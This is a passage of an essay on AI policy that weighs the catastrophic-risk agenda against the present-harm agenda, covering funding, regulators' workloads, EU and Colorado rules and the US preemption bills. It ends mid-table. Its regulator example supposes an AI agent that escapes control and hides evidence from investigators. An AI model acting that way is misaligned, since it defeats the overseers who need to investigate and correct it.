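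The summit shows why public concern is a poor measure of how officials spend their time. Voters can become more afraid of extinction while staying just as afraid of deepfakes, but a minister cannot spend the same hour on both. Officials also don't follow public concern closely. Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, in surveys that began three months after ministers had spent most of a summit on extreme risks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence that individuals aren't distracted, but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. A better test for officials would be to count hearings, legislative drafters and investigators before and after catastrophic risk became prominent.

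### Comparing the money

Money is easier to count than attention, but the available totals count different things.

| Sum | Main purpose | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $336 million | Catastrophic risk | Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety research |
| Over $200 million | Present harms | A 2023 pledge by ten American philanthropies, with no timetable |
| $3.28 million | Present harms | New grants in 2023 from two foundations to three organisations |
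| £100 million | Mostly security and catastrophic risk since 2025 | The starting budget of Britain's AI Security Institute |
| €46.5 million | Both | Funding for the EU's AI Office |

The ratio of $336 million to $200 million, about 1.7, is a poor guide to how much philanthropic money the catastrophic-risk agenda has relative to the other. The larger sum is what one funder has directed to one kind of research, and it leaves out every other donor to the same cause. The smaller sum is a pledge by ten funders, which would come to $50 million a year if spent over four years, or $20 million a year over ten.

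Following the same organisations over time is a better test of whether one agenda's gain was the other's loss. The governance researcher listed grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations to the Algorithmic Justice League, AI for the People and Gebru's institute, DAIR. New grants to the three totalled $3.07 million in 2021 and $3.28 million in 2023. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million for three years in 2021 and $1.1 million for two years in August 2023. Its yearly support for DAIR therefore rose from about $330,000 to $550,000 after the warnings about extinction became prominent.

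The figures cover only three organisations and stop in 2023. Foundations can also take many months to approve a grant, so a slower decline would not have shown up yet. But the figures make a sudden collapse in funding for present harms unlikely. A simple explanation is that the two agendas draw largely on different donors. A foundation that has funded civil rights work for decades probably wouldn't have given the same money to research on controlling superintelligence.

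The two agendas could compete more for public money, because one finance ministry pays for both. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports the figures for Britain and the EU, which come from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They are budgets for whole institutions, so estimating a total for each agenda means deciding how to divide them. Britain's institute also works on fraud and child sexual abuse images, so counting all of its £100 million as money for catastrophic risk would overstate that agenda's funding and favour its critics.

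Public spending on present harms is also harder to see. A government that sets up an institute to test frontier models gives it a name and a budget. When an anti-discrimination agency investigates hiring software, it usually pays for this out of the same budget as its other cases. Comparisons of named AI budgets therefore tend to understate what governments spend on present harms, and the accounts don't show by how much.

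### A hundred weeks of investigation

Suppose an AI regulator has 100 investigator-weeks a year, roughly the work of two people. A warning that a company has lost control of an AI agent takes 20 weeks to investigate, and a complaint that software wrongly denied someone a welfare benefit takes two. The regulator can therefore handle five warnings or 50 complaints a year. Now suppose that campaigners for both agendas win a law requiring companies and public agencies to report both kinds of incident. The law would count as a synergy in any mapping of where the agendas align, but the regulator would still have to choose which reports to investigate.

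Each warning the regulator investigates takes as much staff time as ten benefit complaints. If it investigates three warnings, it has 40 weeks left for 20 complaints, and the other 30 families wait. People who think loss of control could kill millions will consider this a small sacrifice, but those who think the danger is made up will object that families went without money while investigators read computer logs.

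The regulator still makes a choice when it adopts a neutral-sounding procedure. If it receives five warnings and 95 complaints, the full workload is 290 weeks, and it can do about a third of that in the year. If it takes cases in the order they arrive, it would finish about 33 complaints and perhaps one warning, with a second warning unfinished at the end of the year. If the legislature judges the regulator by the number of cases it closes, the manager has a strong reason to ignore the warnings. If the regulator ranks reports by the worst harm they could lead to, the warnings would use up the whole year.

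Screening each warning briefly before deciding whether to investigate it fully can reduce the conflict. The regulator might spend two weeks on each of the five warnings, find that four are false alarms, and spend another 18 weeks on the fifth. This would take 28 weeks and leave time for 36 complaints. It works only if two weeks are enough to recognise a false alarm, which is doubtful when the system under investigation may have hidden evidence. The regulator could also group complaints. If 50 families had trouble with the same software, one longer investigation might help all of them.

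More money would also help, because with 290 weeks the regulator could investigate everything. But someone who can reconstruct what an AI agent did on a company's servers may know nothing about welfare law. As with advisory panels, the regulator has already made much of the choice between harms when it decides which skills to advertise for.

### Europe's postponed rules

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission's AI Office has sole authority to enforce the rules for general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), while national authorities police most high-risk systems. The Commission gained the power to fine model developers on 2 August 2026. The main duties for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to start on the same day.

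The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) delayed the EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as lifts, now apply from 2 August 2028. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the postponed uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

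| Rules | Start | Main enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | AI Office |
| Ban on nudification systems | 2 December 2026 | AI Office or national authorities, depending on the system |
| High-risk uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | Mostly national authorities |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Mostly national authorities |

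The ban on nudification apps, which turn ordinary photos into realistic nude images without the person's consent, is some evidence against a clear victory for the catastrophic-risk agenda. The ban covers systems built for this purpose or for making child sexual abuse material. It also covers general image tools that foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images because their developers have not taken reasonable precautions. In January the Commission had opened an investigation into X after sexual images made with its Grok tool appeared on the platform, as Help Net Security reported in *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

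The ban also carries heavier penalties than the rules for frontier models. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, compared with €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, according to Politis in *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The Omnibus also helped the fight against discrimination by letting more companies process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to find and correct bias in their systems. But legislators ranked one present harm above another when they used the same law to postpone protection for job applicants and introduce protection for women and children whose photos strangers had misused.

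The push for the delay came from elsewhere. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that businesses were worried about the August date because they lacked technical standards and guidance. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. Under its proposal, the duties would have begun six or 12 months after it confirmed that standards were ready, so they might have started before December 2027. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, rejected that mechanism and chose fixed dates, according to the law firm's later note, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. In the law itself, legislators justified the delay by saying that the standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were both late.

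None of these accounts mentions catastrophic-risk advocates asking for the postponement. Nor did the delay free anyone to work on frontier models, since national inspectors who check hiring software aren't reassigned as engineers at the EU's AI Office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the delay left the Office's powers over general-purpose models unchanged. The present-harm agenda did lose 16 months, but on this evidence the causes were slow preparation and business pressure.

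National preparation was slow. Governments had until August 2025 to name a single contact point for market surveillance, but by March 2026 only eight had told the Commission they had done so, according to Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), which cites the European Parliament's researchers. The AI Office was further along. In July 2026 it had 145 staff, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). The Commission had proposed 38 more posts, which still depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

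These figures cannot be compared with a total for high-risk systems, because the inspectors for those systems work, or will work, for 27 governments. Their number could eventually be many times the AI Office's staff. But in 2026 the EU had a functioning team for the most capable models, while many countries had not confirmed where people should send complaints about other AI systems. The EU team is also small for its task. Pour Demain, the think tank that had joined the protest over bias in the code of practice, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, more than twice the two teams' current size.

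The AI Office is starting to face the choice in the investigator example. It now also polices AI applications that a company builds on its own model, and AI built into the largest online platforms. A complaint about a chatbot that undresses people in photos could therefore go to the same office as a report of an agent that has escaped control. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, told Soares that only about 35 people there work on enforcement. She wanted them to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, perhaps starting with cyberattacks, and not to neglect biological risks and loss of control just because there had been no visible warning.

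This advice is sensible if the largest dangers come from the most capable models, but it would leave less time for policing smaller developers whose chatbots harm people in ordinary ways. Under the Omnibus, when a national authority asks the AI Office to act on an application that only the Office can police, the Office has four months to say whether it will, and must give reasons if it won't. This is a useful safeguard because someone whose complaint is passed over for work on a frontier model could at least find out why, provided their country has set up the contact point for such requests.

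### Colorado's law on automated decisions

Colorado passed the best-known American law against AI discrimination in 2024, but it never took effect. It would have required companies to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Legislators first delayed it until June 2026. On 27 April 2026, after Elon Musk's company xAI sued, a federal court ordered the attorney general not to enforce it. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, which *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) describes as concerned mainly with notice.

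The new law applies from 1 January 2027. A company must tell people when software materially influences an important decision about them, such as one on a job, loan or housing. If the decision goes against them, the company must explain the software's role within 30 days, and they can ask for a person to reconsider. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). Existing discrimination law still applies, but companies no longer have the 2024 law's general duty to look for discrimination before it happens.

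The budget is smaller than the regulator's in the example. Legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 and 0.4 of a lawyer's post for one year (about 21 weeks of work), all for writing rules. The original estimate was $100,403 and 0.8 of a post, according to the Colorado Joint Budget Committee's *JBC Staff Fiscal Analysis* (2026). For the following year, Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026) lists no extra staff. Investigators will rank complaints about AI alongside all other complaints about deceptive business practices, with whatever resources the department has.

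Applicants rejected by software will therefore compete for investigators' time with people cheated by car dealers or roofing companies. No loss-of-control investigations are in the queue, so the catastrophic-risk agenda is not to blame for the shortage, at least in Colorado. Musk did support the pause letter, but self-interest is enough to explain why an AI company would sue over rules that bind AI companies.

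Other businesses have also pressed for more time. The attorney general kept the January date in the draft rules but promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) replied for the US Chamber of Commerce that such a promise isn't binding, and asked for at least 12 months after the final rules. The Chamber has a point about predictability, since the draft doesn't define "egregious". But another year would make Coloradans wait until late 2027 or longer for protections that legislators first approved in 2024.

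*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement was still suspended in October 2026. The court's order also covers laws that amend the 2024 act, and it lasts until the attorney general has finished the rules and the court has ruled in xAI's case. If an employer ignores its new duties before then, the attorney general cannot bring a case, and the law gives rejected applicants no new right to sue if they receive no explanation.

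## Federal override of state AI laws as a test of the coalition

A court order has suspended Colorado's rules on automated decisions, and Congress could cancel them. Under the doctrine of preemption, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, and Congress can also forbid states to regulate a subject at all. Preemption matters to both agendas because states have written most of America's AI rules. California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier models, and other state laws cover discrimination, consumer protection or children's use of chatbots.

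Preemption can split the two camps because Congress can trade one kind of law for another. For example, Congress could set strict rules for frontier models and, to win the industry's support, cancel every state law on hiring software. People worried about loss of control would get rules that cover the whole country, while job applicants would lose protection they already had. If Congress instead cancelled all state AI laws and put nothing in their place, both camps would lose and could easily work together, as they did in 2025.

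### The moratorium and the executive order

In May 2025 a House committee voted to bar states and local governments from regulating AI, as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. Civil rights and consumer groups objected that states had begun to protect people as AI spread into hiring, housing, health care and policing (National Consumer Law Center, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws*, 2025). The House passed a ten-year ban anyway. A Senate committee then rewrote it so that states would have to comply to get money from a federal broadband programme, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*.

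The opponents included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a non-profit that Leicht counts among the most prominent AI safety groups. It ran a petition with Public Citizen, a consumer group, and Accountable Tech, which campaigns against large technology companies. The petition gathered over 25,000 signatures in two weeks, according to MacKenzie's *Coalition Petition Effort Opposes State AI Law Preemption*, an ARI announcement. ARI's president, the former congressman Brad Carson, mostly defended laws his partners favored. In Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate*, his examples of what the ban could destroy were transparency requirements, rules for young people online and protections for artists.

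On 1 July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state AI laws from the tax bill, as 13 WHAM reported in *Debate over regulating AI remains despite being stripped from tax bill* (2025). The vote resembled one of Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements. A senator who valued a state's child safety law and another who hoped for a state law on frontier models could both vote to remove the ban without discussing which law mattered more.

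Supporters of preemption next tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. Negotiators left it out of the text they released on 7 December, after opposition from both parties, according to Demand Progress' *AI Preemption* (2026). Trump had called in November for "one Federal Standard", and in December he signed an executive order on a national AI framework. But a president can't repeal a state law by executive order. Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption would need a compromise between the parties. Democrats would want something in return, and federal regulation of frontier models was an obvious offer.

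### Leicht's proposed deal

Anton Leicht had proposed such a bargain in autumn 2025, before the executive order. Leicht's *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* starts from the fact that the alliance against the moratorium was defensive. Unions and child safety groups readily opposed a ban that threatened the laws each of them valued. He doubted that they would work as hard for rules on frontier models, since a group worried about jobs can usually find a bill that deals only with jobs.

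Some safety advocates hoped to add their own clauses to their allies' bills. Leicht thought other negotiators would cut those clauses first. Suppose a child safety bill also gives federal officials the power to test frontier models, and industry lobbyists offer to stop fighting the bill if that power is removed. The child safety groups could refuse, but they would risk losing their own bill to protect someone else's clause. Leading the Future, a political fund with an initial $100 million from the technology industry, made such cuts more likely. Leicht expected it couldn't defeat a popular bill but could get an unpopular clause removed.

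He therefore wanted safety advocates to settle with the industry while they still had influence. Under the deal, Congress would pass rules on frontier models and, in exchange, preempt state laws on frontier models and some other subjects. He thought that copying California's SB 53 into federal law wouldn't be enough for safety advocates to risk their alliances. They would need at least some testing before release, or light regulation of the companies themselves.

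The deal would mainly hurt the present-harm agenda. Leicht wanted the preemption to be broader than the regulation, and he advised safety advocates not to add "current-harms-language" because it would make the deal less attractive to the industry. The federal law would therefore override some state laws on present harms without replacing them. He suggested that parallel federal action on issues such as child safety could address some objections, but Congress might pass the deal and never take up the parallel bill.

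Leicht acknowledged the risk to trust and advised starting the negotiations in private, because safety organisations would lose standing in their coalition if the talks failed and their allies found out. He suggested that groups with close ties to the coalition could voice "mild alibi reservations" in public while telling congressional offices that they weren't fighting the deal. An ally who learned of this later would have good reason not to sign the next joint letter.

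A week later, in *The Devil You Know*, Leicht added that the technology-friendly officials then in the Trump administration were better partners than their likely successors, whom he expected to be populists with a poor grasp of AI. The argument is about timing as much as policy, and it holds only if the terms would get worse for safety advocates the longer they waited.

### The Great American AI Act

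Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a deal of roughly this kind on 4 June 2026. Their Great American AI Act was a 269-page discussion draft, according to Axios's *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Large developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risk, report serious incidents, and hire auditors licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Developers could be fined up to $1 million a day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office. The draft authorised $100 million a year for the center, which had $15 million.

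Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called this the best federal framework for frontier safety publicly introduced so far. Bullock, who describes himself as "an AI safety guy", thought it would improve on Illinois's audits in particular, because the federal center could write conflict-of-interest rules and revoke a careless auditor's licence. He also found gaps. For example, it wasn't clear what would happen to a developer whose auditor found its precautions inadequate.

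In exchange, the draft would have suspended for three years state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. States could still enforce civil rights, privacy and labour laws, and could regulate how people used AI once a developer had released it. In *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), Trahan's office said that, besides California's laws on frontier models, the suspension would cover AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, which requires large AI companies to watermark synthetic images, audio and video.

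These laws were awkward to trade away because Gebru and colleagues had called for both measures, and the pause letter had called for watermarks. Trahan's office argued that AB 2013 burdens start-ups and open-source developers because it has no size threshold, and that voluntary federal standards could replace compulsory watermarks. The first point is reasonable, but an exemption for small developers would have addressed it without cancelling the law for large ones.

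The draft might also have reached further than Trahan's office said. In an earlier case about California's meat laws, the Supreme Court held that a ban on selling certain meat was in effect an order to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate. Bullock expected courts to reason similarly about AI. For example, a state might forbid chatbots to encourage self-harm among children. If a company can comply by adding a filter after release, the law probably survives. If it can comply only by retraining the model, a court might treat the law as a rule on development and strike it down. Bullock thought courts would almost certainly strike down Texas's ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. He grouped Colorado's new law with it, which is more debatable because that law's main duties fall on companies that use the software.

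Discrimination shows why the line between development and use matters. A state could still have punished an employer whose hiring software rejected applicants unlawfully, but it couldn't have required the developer to test the underlying model for bias during training. CDT had objected to a similar gap in the EU's code of practice. MacKenzie reported in *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress* that more than 200 state lawmakers raised this kind of law in a letter to Congress on 16 June.

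Bullock concluded that the draft would do more harm than good unless its preemption was narrowed. His main reason was that it would block the stronger laws states would probably pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029 as AI became more dangerous. Someone who cares only about catastrophic risk could oppose the draft for that reason.

### The campaign against Trahan

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) opposed the bill before it was public. According to MacKenzie's *Voters Warn Trahan*, ARI launched a petition in May with Public Citizen, Demand Progress, Encode and others, asking Trahan not to sponsor preemption. Leicht had earlier cited Encode, a youth organisation, as a model of a narrow group. On the Monday before the draft came out, ARI announced advertisements in Trahan's district. After the release, Carson said in ARI's *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws* that tying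 state lawmakers' hands would be "a generational mistake".

In July, Leicht complained in *The Flood* that this campaign's advertisements linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings, and ignored what the draft would do for safety. ARI's own account largely supports his description of what the advertisements covered. MacKenzie, in *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*, wrote that they highlighted risks to children and civil rights. Keller, in *Keller on states' rights and a bizarre AI battle*, described one that set headlines about chatbots, a suicide and a school shooting to "Amazing Grace". Carson was more careful in a newspaper article, acknowledging that the draft would not ban every state AI law.

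Leicht's account is less accurate about the order of events. He presents the advertisements as a reaction to the draft, but ARI launched them three days before it was published, so they could hardly have discussed its safety provisions in detail. The timing doesn't entirely excuse ARI, because the group committed itself to a public fight before the public knew what safety advocates would get in return.

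Safety groups' objections were also more varied than Leicht suggests. In a Roll Call story carried by ArcaMax, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. But he opposed the preemption and thought the draft fell short on safety too.

Leicht wondered how many members of Congress the campaign had scared away. The public record shows no defections. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists all four members who joined Trahan and Obernolte in June (Scott Franklin, Suhas Subramanyam, Erin Houchin and Scott Peters) as sponsors of the version introduced in July. It lists no new sponsors, but the record would not show members who quietly decided not to join. Other people also gave members reasons to stay away. The co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", as Tech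 Policy Press reported in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Industry and labour groups also opposed it, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

Leicht conceded that the draft was probably "never going to pass anyway". He worried more that other politicians who wanted to make hard trades for frontier safety would see what had happened to Trahan and decide not to try.

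### Narrower preemption in July, and none in December

Trahan and Obernolte introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would let the commerce secretary suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that the June summary didn't mention. But the bill lacked the June draft's protection for whistleblowers, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* predicted that the new regulator would have fewer resources than the June draft offered.

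The preemption was much narrower. The bill's text, given in the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. States could still protect children and regulate companies that use AI. On this wording, California could keep its laws on training data and watermarks.

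ARI welcomed the change but still objected. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson pointed out that the preemption would begin at once, while a market of licensed auditors would take years to develop. The June preemption would have ended after three years, but the July version had no end date. He also warned that courts might apply the preemption to laws that protect patients and consumers.

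The bill's text partly supports that warning. The clause on incident reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", with catastrophic harm as only one of several examples, and the bill counts anyone who builds a model as a developer. If a state required small companies to report each time their medical chatbots gave a patient dangerous advice, a court might strike down the requirement even though the companies' models would be far too small for the federal reporting rules to cover. The sponsors probably didn't intend this, since their *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Adding the word "catastrophic" to the clause would largely fix the problem.

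Public Knowledge, another consumer group, was more satisfied and called the bill "the best proposal (so far)", according to a release from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. So at least one group outside the safety camp would support frontier rules once they no longer threatened most other state laws.

By December, Trahan had revised the bill again. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared it with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a rival House discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Trahan's bill is the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would set mandatory standards, place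 government evaluators inside companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Leicht had predicted that the opportunity for frontier rules would shrink after the November 2026 midterm elections. A month after the elections, the proposals were stronger and required the states to give up less. But ARI's strategy may not be the reason. Bullock traces the change in Washington to April, when Anthropic announced a model with unprecedented hacking skills. The elections also gave Democrats control of Congress from January. None of the three bills has become law. Obernolte, who had long wanted preemption, is not formally a sponsor of Trahan's latest version, and the SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. Leicht had warned that a bill from one party was unlikely to pass the Senate.

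### What each agenda gains and loses

| Option | Catastrophic-risk agenda | Present-harm agenda |
|---|---|---|
| No federal law | Keeps state frontier laws and the chance to strengthen them; gets no federal regulator | Keeps all state laws; gets no new protection |
| Frontier rules with broad preemption (June draft) | Gains national audits and a better-funded agency; loses stronger state laws for three years | Keeps general laws and rules on use; loses rules on training data and watermarks, and perhaps some on chatbots |
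| Frontier rules with narrow preemption (July bill) | Gains national audits and a power to halt models; loses state frontier rules with no end date | Keeps most state laws; may lose some incident reporting |
| Frontier rules with no preemption of stronger state laws (December bills) | Gains federal rules and keeps stronger state laws; may lose Republican votes | Keeps stronger state laws; gains little directly from the frontier rules |

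For the present-harm agenda, the first and last options are almost the same. Its supporters have no reason to block frontier rules that do not affect their own laws, but they also have little reason to spend money or call in favours to pass them. This supports Leicht's doubt that the alliance against the moratorium could become an alliance for frontier rules.

Supporters of the catastrophic-risk agenda would prefer the last option, but they also have to consider which bill can pass. Suppose that federal rules are worth 10 points to them and that broad preemption subtracts 3 because it blocks stronger state laws. A deal that includes both is then worth 7 points if it passes, or 2.1 points on average if it has a 30% chance of passing. They should therefore hold out for a bill without preemption only if that bill has more than a 21% chance. Present-harm advocates would lose laws under the deal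 and gain little from either bill, so they would prefer to hold out whatever the odds. The two agendas conflict when the bill without preemption has less than a 21% chance of passing.

### Loyalty or a lost opportunity

ARI's conduct in 2026 can be read as loyalty to its allies. Consumer and child safety groups had helped to defeat a moratorium that would also have blocked state laws on frontier models. A year later, ARI refused a deal that would have cancelled some of the laws those groups cared about. If ARI had accepted, those groups might have concluded that safety advocates would abandon a coalition as soon as someone offered them a deal.

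On the other reading, ARI gave up a real safety gain to hold a coalition together. The June draft would have given the federal government licensed auditors and more than six times as much money for its AI center. Sponsors can narrow a discussion draft, as Trahan and Obernolte soon did, so a group that put safety first could have praised the federal rules and asked for changes to the rest. Bullock took roughly this approach and worried that people who rejected the draft out of hand didn't see how urgent federal action was.

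Both readings assume that ARI saw the draft as good for safety, but it may not have. Bullock reached the same verdict on the unamended draft largely because of its effect on future state laws. One of ARI's criticisms of the July bill was that developers would decide for themselves whether a risky model's benefits justified releasing it. ARI could therefore have opposed the June draft on safety grounds alone, although its advertisements gave voters other reasons.

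ARI's private dealings with Trahan's office before June would help establish its motives. If its staff mostly asked for stronger audits and room for future state laws on frontier models, concern about safety explains the opposition well. If they said they would accept the frontier rules but couldn't abandon their partners' laws, loyalty to those partners explains it better. The July bill is a poor test because its preemption was so narrow that ARI could have supported it without giving up much that its partners wanted. A better test would be a bill with strong frontier rules that cancelled only laws like AB 2013.

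The loss from the refusal depends on whether the June draft could have passed. If its chance was 5%, a deal that would have gained 7 points had an expected gain of only 0.35 points. Interviews with members who considered sponsoring it could show whether the advertisements changed their minds. The loss will also look smaller if Congress passes equally strong rules in 2027 without preemption, and larger if the December bills fail for lack of Republican votes. Part of the gain may come without Congress, since Trump's AI task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. However, a president can withdraw such a demand more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

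The allies' conduct will show whether ARI's loyalty to them was worthwhile. Lobbyists may eventually offer to accept a federal child safety law if its sponsors drop the audits of frontier models or agree to override SB 53. If child safety groups and unions reject that offer, ARI will have gained something from its refusal in June. If they accept it, Leicht will have been right that a junior partner can expect little.

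## When stressing common ground helps and when it hides a choice

The groups that defeated the 2025 moratorium never had to decide which state law they most wanted to save. Political scientists have described two ways a coalition can avoid such a question. Someone can keep it off the agenda, or the members can unite behind an idea so vague that they overlook their differences.

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz explained agenda control in 1962, when many researchers measured power by who got their way in official decisions. Bachrach and Baratz argued that people also exercise power by limiting decisions to "safe" issues, which they can do through a community's values as well as its institutions and procedures. Suppose that a town council holds ten votes in a year, all on roads and parks, and residents win six. The residents look powerful, but if a factory owner's allies set the agenda and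 never schedule a vote on the factory's smoke, counting votes will miss the town's most important conflict.

Such "nondecision-making" is hard to prove because a topic can be missing for many reasons. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objected that Bachrach and Baratz had not separated covert control from a more general bias in how a community works, and that their approach didn't help researchers study real cases. Anyone who accuses a coalition of keeping an issue off the agenda should therefore look for evidence, such as a clause dropped between drafts or a group that unsuccessfully asked for a topic to be included.

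In 2016 Béland and Cox used the term "coalition magnet" for an idea ambiguous enough to attract groups with different interests. A "policy entrepreneur" has to use the idea to bring the groups together. One of their examples is sustainability. A fishing company might support it to protect next year's catch, and an environmental group to protect the fish. Both can back a limit on catches and then disagree about what it should be. The policy entrepreneur may know exactly what each group takes the word to mean, whereas in a conflationary alliance everyone may misunderstand everyone else. Béland and Cox nevertheless regard coalition magnets as a path to reform, and some vagueness may be necessary to get any limit at all.

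### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

"Pro-human" works much like "sustainability". On 4 March 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter three years earlier, released *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles. In total, 908 people and 313 organisations have now signed it, including Yoshua Bengio, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was a national security adviser to President Obama. The institute's announcement, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), also lists the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America.

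Several of the principles concern catastrophic risk. The signatories want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. They also want powerful systems to have off-switches, and they want to rule out systems that can copy or improve themselves. Other principles address harms that have already begun. Under these, companies should test chatbots before release to see whether they increase suicidal thoughts, label content that people could mistake for human work, and let people delete their personal data from training sets. Developers would be liable for defects, and executives could face criminal penalties for catastrophic harm or for prohibited systems aimed at children.

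Not everyone who signed accepts all of this. Meredith Whittaker signed, although she has called existential risk from AI a "ghost story". The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the safety movement's new allies don't necessarily share its most extreme fears. They don't have to, because under the version on the meeting's website, signatories need only agree with the "spirit" of the principles.

None of the 33 principles mentions discrimination, bias, or the use of AI in hiring or policing. Angela Lipps could perhaps appeal to the principle that people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm and who is responsible, but nothing in the text would limit police use of facial recognition. Most of the present harms that do appear, such as chatbots that exploit children's emotions, worry both conservatives and progressives. The text therefore gives some present harms priority over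 others, which a simple contrast between the two agendas would not show.

The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, founded by America's largest union federation, supplied some of the missing material in a supplemental statement. It supported the spirit of the principles but warned of "discriminatory and anti-worker outcomes". It asked for stronger collective bargaining and protection of workers' civil rights, and it refused to concede that AI adoption is inevitable. Researchers studying nondecisions should look for statements like this, because a supporter thought it necessary to raise these subjects separately. But the statement doesn't show that anyone had blocked them. Perhaps nobody proposed a principle on discrimination, or perhaps the drafters expected conservatives to object to one.

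About 90 people met in New Orleans in January to ratify a joint text. According to Nguyen's (2026) report for The Verge, *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, at least 94% of them approved every position in it. That figure covers only the positions in the final text, and the published record doesn't show whether others were dropped for lack of support. Suppose the organisers had kept only principles with 90% approval, and that 70 of the 90 people had wanted a principle against racial bias in policing. That principle would have been left out despite 78% support, and the final text would still have looked almost unanimous. The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, which forbids participants to reveal who said what, so outsiders can't easily find out whether anything like this happened.

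Opinion polls can also show broad support without showing what voters would put first. According to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, opened the meeting by stressing that 95% of both Democrats and Republicans want AI regulated. In a poll of 1,004 likely voters published with the declaration, 73% wanted protection for children from manipulative AI, 72% wanted companies to be legally responsible for harms, and 69% wanted a ban on superintelligence until someone proves it safe. Voters could support all three, so these figures don't show which measure they would give up to get the others.

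The signatories also describe the same text in different ways. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, presented the principles as a defence of families against a "transhumanist project". In its petition *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), the campaign group Ekō attacks billionaires, surveillance, and rising energy and healthcare bills. Both groups could support a law against chatbots that manipulate children, but a tax on AI companies to pay for healthcare would probably divide them.

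Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers and helped draft the principles, gave Nguyen a good reason to accept such vague wording. Her union could campaign for child safety on its own, but lawmakers would feel more pressure if churches, other unions and some political opponents joined in. She saw the principles as a starting point. They involve no appointments or budget decisions, so the signatories can put off ranking their priorities for now without leaving the ranking to someone else.

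### How researchers deal with the divide

Unlike a short public statement, a research paper has plenty of room for disagreement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined how often researchers discuss disagreement in their papers. They distinguish four "modes" of dealing with the tension between AI ethics and AI safety.

| Mode | What researchers do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
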